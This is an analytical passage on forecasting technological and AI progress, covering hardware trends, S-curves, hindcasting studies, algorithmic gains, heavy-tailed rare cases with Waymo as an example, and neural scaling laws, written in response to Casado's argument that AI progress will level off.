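Designers could no longer use the extra transistors to run one processor faster, so they put several processors, or cores, on each chip. They also built accelerators, which contain thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers. Accelerators suit neural networks, where most of the computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, but they do little to speed up work that has to run in sequence.

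Different measures of computer performance therefore grew at different rates after 2004. In their standard textbook on computer design, John Hennessy and David Patterson put the growth in single-processor performance at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% until 2011, 12% until 2015 and about 3.5% after that. Supercomputers, which have many processors, improved much faster. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by their speed on a standard problem in linear algebra, performed 60 billion operations per second in June 1993 and 34 quadrillion in June 2013. That is a doubling every 12 to 13 months. The stall in clock speeds did not slow this growth, because builders bought more processors and used more electricity.

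Growth slowed later, with the record doubling only about every 26 months since 2013 and reaching 1.8 quintillion operations per second by November 2025. Extending the trend from the list's first 20 years over the next 12 would have overestimated the record by a factor of about 70. This forecast would have failed because the doubling time changed, not because supercomputers reached a ceiling, but the change made nearly as much difference as a ceiling would have.

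### How levelling curves add up to an exponential

The long record of transistor counts spans several changes in materials, in the shape of the transistor and in the light used to print it. To see how a series of S-curves can produce steady growth, suppose that technology A has a ceiling of 8 units and reaches half of it in year 3, B has a ceiling of 64 and reaches half in year 9, and C has a ceiling of 512 and reaches half in year 15. Each follows a logistic curve that starts by doubling every year. The last column shows an exponential that doubles every two years.

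| Year | A | B | C | Best available | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 7.9 | 32 | 7.9 | 32 | 20 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 15 | 8.0 | 63 | 256 | 256 | 161 |
| 18 | 8.0 | 64 | 455 | 455 | 455 |

Although every technology in the table levels off, the best available technology never differs from the exponential by more than a factor of 1.6. But the example generously assumes that each ceiling is eight times the last and that each successor arrives six years after the one before. If C comes six years late, the best available performance is unchanged up to year 12, then stays near 64 until year 18, when the exponential has reached 455. If C never comes, performance stays near 64 permanently. Forecasters couldn't see this plateau coming from the best available performance,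 but they could from C's own performance, which in year 9 is 7.9 units if C is on time and only 0.1 if it is late.

Sometimes no successor arrives. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that after the Egyptians finished their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. A better technology may also fail to spread once it exists. Knowledge at Wharton's *What makes emerging technologies click* describes research by Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner into why some new technologies displace old ones quickly while others take decades or never catch on. Kapoor and Adner studied the ecosystem around each technology as well as the technology itself. For example, a faster chip is of little use until software exists for it.

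People can also misjudge the limit of a technology, or help to create that limit. In a 1992 paper on the limits of the technology S-curve, Clayton Christensen found that disk-drive components did follow S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels for different firms. Some firms got far more out of an old component than their competitors did. Christensen suggested that forecasting that a technology is mature might itself cause a lack of progress, because a firm that expects no more progress stops funding it. Firms that hurried to the next component gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old one.

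### Testing smooth trends on past data

A few researchers have tested forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date and then comparing it with what happened.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using 10 to 39 years of data on each. They measured progress by inflation-adjusted cost per unit. One rule was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. It treats cost as a power law of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind. A rule combining the two fitted past data well but made large errors on new data, so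 the researchers dropped it from the final comparison.

The two laws performed alike because production tended to grow exponentially. If cost falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles, and production doubles every two years, cost falls by 20% every two years, and nobody can tell from the data whether time or production is responsible. The laws' predictions differ when production growth changes. If production starts doubling every four years instead, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall half as fast, while Moore's predicts no change. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later test, found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law gave a large error, the other's error was usually in the same direction.

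Forecast errors grow quickly with the time horizon. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The high end of the range is four times the low end for 2020 and more than 27 times for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how such errors grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: every year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A forecaster who estimates the average from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead can expect a squared error roughly proportional to

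τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from future shocks, which more data cannot remove. The second comes from error in estimating the trend, which shrinks as the record gets longer. If the trend is estimated from only five yearly changes, the second term is larger than the first for forecasts more than five years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond tested this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, once they allowed for the tendency of a good or bad year to carry over into the next. For example, the cost of a transistor fell by an average of about 39% a year. Under their formula, a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes is a 148-fold fall, with a standard error of a factor of about 5.5 in either direction. Using all 37 changes in the record reduces this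 to a factor of about 3.2. The forecast is useful for planning, but a firm that treated the 148-fold figure as exact could be badly wrong.

The study is the best evidence that simple extrapolation works, but its sample favours that conclusion. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop. About three quarters of the remaining technologies are chemicals and metals, and only four are computer hardware. Many of the chemical series end around 1972, when the book that supplied the data came out, so any later flattening is missing. Even so, progress showed some sign of being slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though the researchers could not detect a bias at shorter horizons.

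Neither study tested an S-curve. The six rules in Nagy and colleagues' study have no ceiling, so the results show that trends without a ceiling have forecast costs fairly well over a decade or two. They don't show whether a sigmoid would have done better.

### Steps and waits

In a 2005 study of 14 technologies in four markets, the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that most did not follow a single S-curve. Performance tended to stay level for years, jump, and then stay level again, a pattern that fits neither side's view well.

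Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. It uses a technology's own history and the typical behaviour of the others to estimate how large its next improvement will be and when it will come. The steps vary greatly, with an average gain of about 12% after a wait of nearly 20 years for the incandescent bulb and a ninefold gain every two years for optical fibre.

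The researchers collected data on 26 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. They tested the models on 25 of these, because the other had only one observation. For each year they recorded the performance of the best product on sale. They fitted each model to all but the most recent five years, then measured how far its forecasts for those five years missed. The table shows the median errors on a logarithmic scale, where 0.20 means missing by about 22% and 0.45 by about 57%. In the last column, the models also used information such as the year a technology appeared and the number of its competitors. The Bass curve, which comes from the study of product sales, and the Gompertz curve, which comes from the study of human mortality, are S-shaped alternatives to the logistic.

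| Model | History alone | With added information |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | (not applicable) |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

As Casado would expect, the S-curves clearly beat the exponential when the forecasts used only historical data. But assuming no change for five years beat every model except Step And Wait. The added information also removed the logistic curve's advantage over the exponential. Sood and colleagues found that popular growth laws did not carry over from one technology to another. Magnetic storage took about 28 months to double in performance, not the 12 to 18 months that people in the industry often quoted.

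Part of the disagreement with Nagy and colleagues comes from what each group measured. The cost of making something falls through many small changes in the factory, while the performance of the best product on sale can change only when a firm releases a better one. Five years is also a short test for a technology like the light bulb, which often goes longer than that without improving, but a forecast of no change would be a poor one for computer memory over 20 years.

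Sood and colleagues also found that newer technologies improve faster, in larger steps and with shorter waits between them. They took this to mean that technological progress in general is speeding up. Another possible reason is that recent technologies are still on the steep part of their S-curves, whereas the incandescent bulb had been on sale for more than a century.

### How often trends jump

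If progress comes in steps, some may be large enough to make a trend misleading. The research group AI Impacts looked for past cases of this to judge whether AI might advance abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been growing by two a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

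The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 contained a jump of at least a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Ten events caused these largest and clearest jumps, including the first atomic bombs, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is something like an upper limit for technology in general. On average, the largest and clearest jumps accounted for only 14% of a trend's total progress.

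The trends closest to computing were steadier. The researchers found no jump of ten years or more in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in the capacity of telecommunications lines from 1840 to 2015. The error rate in an annual image-recognition contest also didn't jump by that much in 2012, when AlexNet's win turned the field towards neural networks. But this last case is weak evidence because the contest had only two earlier years for comparison.

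Whether a change in a trend counts as a jump can depend on the curve analysts expected. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made 11 jumps of ten years or more between 1637 and 1876 if analysts assume linear or exponential growth, but none if they fit a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. That date would have fallen in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, launched about a decade earlier, weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. It ran at a loss, and according to Grace nobody built a larger ship for some forty years.

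Some jumps in a measure come from steady progress that the measure leaves out. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, a speed that ocean liners reached only around 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aircraft got faster every year but did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly far enough and crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. An unpowered missile has to travel very fast to cover that distance at all, so Grace argues that the jump was predictable from the speed of rockets but not from that of transatlantic bombers.

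A jump may also be the start of faster growth. The highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance rose by 0.4 degrees a year before the discovery of a new class of ceramics in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. A forecaster who accounted for the jump but assumed that growth would return to its old rate would have been wrong again within a few years.

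### Uneven progress in algorithms

Computers also improve through better algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs follow, but this progress is less regular than progress in hardware. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families, each a set of exact methods for solving the same problem. They counted only improvements that changed how the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. For example, with a million items, a method that takes n² steps needs a trillion steps, while one that takes n × log₂ n needs about 20 million. Replacing the first method with the second immediately cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 50,000.

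Such replacements are rare. Families averaged 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm, typically over several decades, and about half barely improved. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone found a way around exponential growth in the number of steps. One example is arranging data in a search tree so that a program finds common items quickly. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method whose number of steps grows only as a power of n. The same year, T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker published one that takes about n × log n steps, and it was still the best exact method when Sherry and Thompson wrote 50 years later.

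The value of a better algorithm depends on the size of the problem, as the table shows. Sherry and Thompson compare algorithmic improvement with the average growth in a standard measure of processor performance from 1978 to 2017.

| Items in the problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
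| One billion | 28% | 43% |

Progress also slowed. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known by then, a share that fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson weren't sure why. Researchers may have found the easy improvements first, or turned to methods that give approximate answers. Some algorithms had also reached a provable optimum. When a limit has been proved, a forecaster can know exactly where it is in advance, which is almost never possible with hardware. For instance, any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs at least about n × log₂ n comparisons in the worst case. Even this limit applies to only one way of stating the problem, and programs that sort whole numbers can get below it by not comparing them in pairs.

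Most machine learning falls outside the study, because training a neural network has no exact answer that an algorithm is guaranteed to find. But the results show the risk of generalising from one well-known success. In 2010 a council advising the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had contributed vastly more than faster processors. Its evidence came from a single family of algorithms, those for solving systems of linear equations.

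### Smooth totals from uneven parts

These studies conflict less than they seem to, since an industry can improve smoothly while its parts improve in jumps. If a component has a 10% chance of doubling its performance each year and otherwise stays the same, it will double once on average over ten years, but there is a 35% chance that it won't improve at all. If 100 such components improve independently, their average performance, calculated on a logarithmic scale, will have doubled after ten years, give or take about 7%. A chart of that average will look like a steady exponential even though none of the components grew exponentially.

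The calculation works only if the components improve independently. Chips from every manufacturer relied on falling voltages, so when voltages stopped falling, clock speeds stalled across the whole industry within a few years. Averaging over more manufacturers would not have made the forecast more reliable. Supercomputer builders avoided this stall for almost nine years because they had another way to add performance.

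The record a forecaster needs therefore depends on the decision. A government planning for the total computing power available in ten years should start from the aggregate trend, with error margins as wide as Farmer and Lafond's. A company choosing between two kinds of battery or monitor needs the histories of those two technologies, and the industry's smooth average will mislead it. Sony kept investing in cathode-ray screens after liquid-crystal displays first overtook them in 1996, and later had to form a joint venture with Samsung to make the newer kind.

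Anyone who relies on the aggregate still has to check the components for a shared constraint and for the progress of the current leader's expected replacement, since neither is visible in the aggregate. Casado's observation that individual technologies level off is well supported, at least for the components and products in these studies. To forecast that AI as a whole will level off, he would also have to show that its sources of progress share a limit or that no successor is on the way.

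## Rare cases and the cost of covering them

If Casado's heavy-tail argument holds, every AI system would face the same limit. Systems tend to master common cases first, whatever their design. If most distinct problems are rare, each system eventually has only rare ones left, and its successor has to work through the same ones. Casado thinks people misjudge the pace of AI mainly because they underestimate how many rare problems there are.

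### Two ways to count support tickets

On The Cognitive Revolution, Casado imagined a founder pitching a chatbot that answers 90% of a company's IT support tickets. About 85% of the tickets the bot answers are password resets, and people still have to handle half of the distinct problems, so an investor would be wrong to conclude that 90% of the work is about to disappear. Casado said that support chatbots had been in this state for ten years.

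An example with 1,000 tickets a month and 100 kinds of problem shows that his figures are compatible. The last column gives the time a staff member would need for each ticket.

| Type of ticket | Kinds of problem | Tickets per month | Minutes per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password resets (bot) | 1 | 765 | 2 |
| Other problems the bot can solve | 49 | 135 | 20 |
| Problems left to people | 50 | 100 | 60 |

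The bot answers 900 of the 1,000 tickets but covers only 50 of the 100 kinds of ticket. It cuts the time staff spend on tickets from about 170 hours a month to 100. This saves only 41% of the work, even though the bot answers 90% of the tickets, because the remaining tickets take longest.

As with Casado's search queries, rare cases are the majority here only if each kind of problem counts once, however often it occurs. Casado was aware of this, and said that most of the *new* things a system has to do are exceptions. His argument is therefore stronger for a business that expects a system to take on unfamiliar work than for one that wants to automate its existing workload.

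Rare cases can also stop progress for financial reasons alone. Suppose staff time costs $40 an hour and each kind of problem costs $5,000 to automate. Automating password resets saves about 25 hours a month and pays for itself in five months. Automating one of the 50 hardest kinds saves two hours a month and takes more than five years to pay for itself. The firm will sensibly stop before then, and a chart of its coverage will level off at 90% even though the bot could be extended to handle more. But this ceiling depends on the size of the market. If a supplier sells the same bot to 1,000 firms with the same problems, their combined savings from automating one of the rare kinds will cover the $5,000 in about two days.

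### Self-driving cars since 2005

Casado's main historical example is self-driving. He recalled that in 2003 or 2004 Sebastian Thrun won the Grand Challenge, a driverless vehicle race run by the US military research agency DARPA, with a van that drove itself 1,200 miles. People celebrated as though robotaxis were a solved problem. Twenty years and nearly $100 billion later, Casado said, the economics of a driverless ride were still three times worse than Uber's.

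Casado misremembered the race. No vehicle finished the first one, in 2004, and the best covered only about seven miles. Thrun's team from Stanford won the second, in October 2005, when its modified Volkswagen completed a desert course of about 132 miles in just under seven hours. The correction helps Casado's argument, because the achievement was even further from a taxi service than he thought. The organisers gave the teams the route's coordinates two hours before the start, and the course had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic, so most of the rare cases that make city driving hard never came up.

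Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and took until 2020 to open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024. By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

Waymo's ridership grew very quickly at first. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that it rose from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months, and suggested that it could reach a million by early 2026 at that rate. By September 2026, the same trend would give about 2.7 million rides a week. But growth must have fallen well below that trend, because Waymo had only about 4,000 cars in October, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, and each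 would have needed to complete nearly 100 rides a day.

Growth also slowed in California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used the state regulator's data to estimate that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026. That is 50% more than a year earlier, or a doubling roughly every 20 months, but only 8% above the previous peak in April. Waymo had suspended freeway trips for more than two months, and its fleet may have grown faster than demand. In the third quarter, 47.9% of its California miles carried no rider, up from 41.1% in the second. The slowdown therefore doesn't show that the cars have reached the limit of what they can handle.

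The safety record suggests that driverless cars can handle a great deal. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data so others can check them. It adjusts the benchmarks for where its cars drive, and raises the human rate for injury crashes to include an estimated number of unreported ones.

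IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent study that was also favourable. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety took crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have told the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

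Neither source provides much evidence yet about the very rarest events. Waymo's 95% figure implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Deaths are rarer still, at a little over one per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so even 271 million miles of human driving would involve only about three. Analysts also caution that the cars stay on urban roads mapped in advance, so they avoid many unusual situations (Quartz, 2026).

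Waymo also has people who help when its cars can't resolve a situation. Hubbard counted 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter, or about one for every 25 rides. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same as in the second quarter. If each stop took a remote worker five minutes, the total would be about 13,500 hours. Human drivers averaging 15 miles per hour would have needed 2.2 million hours to cover the same distance. A company can therefore leave many rare cases to people and still remove over 99% of the driving labour. This depends on the car recognising when it needs help, and the cases that matter most for safety are those in which it fails to do so.

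Casado's claim about costs is harder to settle. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, reports Waymo's results together with those of several other ventures. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that this division took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The loss includes the other ventures and spending on expansion, so the cost of a ride can't be worked out from it. Shapira argued in 2024 that a reliable service must eventually be cheaper than Uber, because drivers account for about 60% of the cost of a ride. On a $20 ride, removing the driver would free $12 to pay for sensors, computers, remote staff and extra empty miles. Whether Waymo spends less than this is not public.

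Casado was right that an impressive early success revealed little about how long the remaining work would take, and the division's losses show that investors are still waiting for their return. But self-driving cars are poor evidence for a ceiling. Their usefulness to the public stayed near zero for 15 years and then grew quickly, even though the list of rare cases was as long as ever. Waymo reduced the number of rare cases its cars had to handle by choosing which roads to serve. This differs somewhat from Casado's expectation that people would alter streets to suit the cars, much as farmers plant strawberries in rows to suit picking machines. No company yet has a car that can drive anywhere under all conditions, so his argument still applies to that more general goal.

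### Agents that book trips

Casado forecast that in 2027 agents would get about 80% of the way on tasks such as booking a trip, and that people would then redesign websites to suit them. The redesign has already begun. In September 2025 OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a standard that lets shops accept orders directly from ChatGPT, and a week later Expedia and Booking.com offered apps inside ChatGPT. But some companies have resisted. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon for customers. Casado's comparison with streets and strawberry fields left out the possibility that the owner of the environment may not want the machine there.

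Casado was less right about the order of events, because agents also improved on websites that nobody had redesigned. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, works by clicking and typing in an ordinary browser. The model behind it completed 58% of the tasks on WebArena, a test built on working copies of several kinds of website, whereas the best GPT-4 agent had completed 14% in 2023. Casado had said that greater autonomy would come from adapting the software industry to agents and not from "cracking" generality, but both seem to be happening.

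The 80% forecast can't be scored at the end of 2026, partly because 2027 hasn't begun and partly because Casado didn't say 80% of what. His own support-ticket example shows how much that matters. Suppose 80 of every 100 travel requests are for one person's return flight and a hotel, while the other 20 involve complications such as a visa, a large group or a dog. An agent that can book only the simple trips succeeds 80% of the time, and its users soon learn to arrange the others themselves. An agent that fails on one request in five regardless of difficulty would also score 80%, but its users would have to check every booking. A fair test would use requests that people actually make and report success separately for each kind of trip.

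### A smooth curve from many thresholds

A heavy tail can produce a power law, which has no ceiling, even if a system learns each skill in a single jump. Heavy tails therefore don't imply sigmoidal growth, though Casado argued as if they did.

Suppose each task requires one skill, and the skills are numbered from the most common to the rarest. The share of tasks that require skill k is proportional to 1/k^(1+a), where a is a positive constant. If a is 1, the second skill comes up a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often. The system learns the skills in this order and fails every task whose skill it hasn't yet learned.

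After learning n skills, the system fails on all the tasks that require later ones. Their share of all tasks is the sum of 1/k^(1+a) for every k above n, divided by the same sum over all skills. The first sum is close to the area under the curve from n onwards, which is n^(−a)/a, and the second is a constant, so the share falls roughly as n^(−a).

When a is 1, the sum over all skills is about 1.645, so the unlearned share after n skills is close to 1/(1.645n). It is about 5.8% after ten skills, 0.6% after 100 and 0.06% after 1,000. With a smaller a, the share falls more slowly as skills are learned.

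| Skills learned | Unlearned share, a = 1 | Unlearned share, a = 0.5 | Unlearned share, a = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 24% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 7.6% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 2.4% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006% | 0.08% | 30% |

The heaviest tail in the table fits Casado's description of a problem that is mostly exceptions, since a system with a million skills still fails at 30% of tasks. But each tenfold increase in skills still removes about the same proportion of the remaining failures. Thresholds and a heavy tail can therefore combine to produce a smooth trend, even though they are the two features that made Casado doubt such trends.

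The result depends on counting every occurrence of a task, rather than each kind of task once. If there are a million kinds of task and a is 1, a system with 1,000 skills succeeds on 99.94% of tasks but can do only 0.1% of the kinds. Anyone who counts kinds, as Casado did with support tickets, will find that the system still has almost all of them to learn.

Rare skills may also take a lot of data to learn. Suppose a system needs 100 examples of a skill to learn it, and examples of each skill appear in the data as often as tasks that require it. With a = 1, the system then needs about 16,000 examples in total to learn the tenth skill, 1.6 million for the hundredth and 160 million for the thousandth. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. This is a steep version of the diminishing returns that Casado complained of, but it is still a power law.

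This model has a real ceiling only if we add an assumption, such as that some tasks require skills the system can never learn, or that a necessary resource runs out. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explores the second possibility by extending the model so that both the size of a neural network and the amount of distinct data limit how many skills the network can learn. If developers keep enlarging the network without adding data, the benefit shrinks towards zero. The fixed amount of data then sets the limit, and the tail determines only how much remains unlearned at that point.

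### Evidence that networks learn this way

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed this mechanism to explain why the average error of language models falls smoothly as the models grow, while some of their abilities appear suddenly. The paper calls the separate skills "quanta". If each skill takes up the same number of a network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), doubling the parameters doubles the number of skills, and the error above its minimum falls as a power law in network size.

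They first built an artificial problem in which the assumptions hold. Each input was a string of ones and zeros. One part selected one of 500 subtasks, and the network had to determine whether three digits in the rest of the string added up to an odd or an even number. Each subtask used its own three digits. The researchers made some subtasks much more common than others, with a = 0.4, and trained small networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. Networks learned each subtask only above a rough threshold of size or data, yet the average error over all 500 fell smoothly, close to the predicted power laws.

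This experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the results on real text are less clear. Michaud and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about ten million tokens, the words and pieces of words that such models predict. The average loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 for the six smallest models. The largest didn't fit, and they left it out of the calculation. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory suggests for a prediction that depends on a single skill. For most, it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggested that these predictions draw on several skills, but they acknowledged that learning might instead be gradual.

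They also tried to identify individual skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped tokens that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because such a wide margin also fits quite different values of a.

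Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) provide the best mathematical support in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. They analysed a small network learning to imitate another whose output is a weighted sum of many separate features. The weight of the feature with rank p is proportional to p^(−β), with β greater than ½. They proved that the learner makes almost no progress on a feature for a long time and then learns it within a short interval, at a time roughly proportional to p^β.

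When β = 1, leaving out the feature with rank p adds an error proportional to 1/p², as in the earlier example with a = 1. The learner picks up the hundredth feature about ten times as late as the tenth. After a time t it has learned a number of features proportional to t, and the remaining error is proportional to 1/t. Doubling the training time therefore halves the error, until the learner runs out of neurons. The error then stays near a minimum that only a larger network can reduce, so even in this proof the smooth law holds only while the learner has neurons to spare.

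Ren and colleagues proved, rather than assumed, that a network learns each feature almost separately, even though its neurons affect one another during training. But their proof depends on random inputs and features that don't overlap, conditions very different from those in language.

Later work questions whether language has the same structure. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the theory usually treats skills as independent and leaves out how they build on one another. This dependence seems to matter, since *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. It also cites evidence that performance on groups of examples can improve suddenly without a visible jump in the average loss, which supports the idea that jumps underlie the smooth curve.

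Power laws can also arise in other ways. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) raises doubts about how well simplified models of this kind represent language. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues in which power laws appeared even though the data had no obvious power-law structure. A smooth scaling curve therefore does not prove that a model is learning a heavy tail of skills one at a time. But Casado's inference fails as long as a heavy tail can produce a smooth curve without a ceiling.

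### Whether one ability can cover many rare cases

Casado's argument and the model of separate skills both rest on the assumption that covering one rare case helps little with the others. Shapira rejects that assumption. He thinks systems fail on the last few percent of cases because they lack general intelligence, and that a system that acquired it would handle a great many of those cases together.

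Shapira's examples come from driving. A car might encounter a truck carrying a load of traffic lights, a street festival with its own rules, or another driver who gets out and gives a mistaken explanation. Almost any human situation can occur on a road, so he doubts that engineers could reach 99.99999% reliability by preparing for each one. Because people cope with such situations without having practised them, he concludes that the human brain has some general ability to handle rare cases. He expects AI to need only a few more major ideas to acquire something similar, though he says this could take decades.

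In the earlier example with a = 1, a system that has learned 100 skills fails on 0.6% of tasks. If it then gains a general ability that handles 90% of the remaining cases, whatever their frequency, its failure rate falls to 0.06%. It would have to learn another 900 skills separately to reach the same rate. A general ability could reduce costs just as much. A support bot that can read manuals, inspect a computer and test possible repairs might solve many of the 50 hardest kinds of ticket without anyone spending $5,000 on each kind.

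Shapira also asks how Casado decides which cases are rare. The exact wording of a two-sentence request to ChatGPT is probably new, yet the model usually answers it sensibly. Casado could reply that the request resembles others in the training data, but he would need to have chosen his measure of resemblance before seeing whether the model succeeded. The same difficulty affects any count of distinct cases. In the support example, a company that treats all faulty printers as one kind of problem will report different coverage from one that lists each printer model separately.

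Some rare cases are hard because the necessary information is missing, and general ability alone can't supply it. Neither a clever new employee nor a clever machine can fix an undocumented server without finding out how it works. Shapira's argument doesn't help with such cases. People also specialise, which suggests that general intelligence makes new skills easier to learn, but that learning them still takes effort.

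Researchers could test the two views by keeping some kinds of task out of a system's training. A system that learns skills separately should keep failing on those kinds however well it does on others, while one with a general ability should improve on them as its other results improve. Researchers could also sort a system's failures by how common each kind of task is. On the separate-skills view, each new model masters the next most common kinds but still fails on the rarest. On Shapira's view, failure rates should fall on common and rare kinds alike, even when the tasks are largely unrelated.

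Waymo took about four years to go from its first city to its fourth, and about two more to reach 14, which suggests that much of what its cars learn in one city carries over to the next, although money and permits also played a part. But the rate of remote-assistance stops stayed constant between two consecutive quarters, so it gives no sign that the cars suddenly mastered the remaining cases in that period. Because Waymo's system only drives, we can't infer from its record whether an ability learned in one field helps in another. Casado's later conclusion that no model is good only at coding is more relevant to that question, and it is much closer to Shapira's view of the tail than to the one Casado defended in 2024.

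## Training compute, model error and test scores

Forecasts of AI capability often start from training compute, because developers can plan how much of it to buy. Scaling laws predict a model's loss from that compute. Lower loss usually brings higher test scores, but this relationship has a different shape from the one between compute and loss, and is much less dependable. Casado's remark that each equal improvement takes about ten times the resources of the last is roughly right for some of these measures and wrong for others.

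### From compute to loss

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. Training reduces the average loss.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell as a power law of model size, data and training compute, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut loss by about 11%. Their formulas let loss approach zero, but the researchers expected the trend to flatten before then because nobody can predict text perfectly.

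Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the floor into the law in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A/N^a is the error from having too small a network, and B/D^b is the error from having too little data. E, the irreducible loss, remains however large N and D become. From more than 400 training runs they estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With a fixed amount of data, loss flattens at E + B/D^b, which can be well above E.

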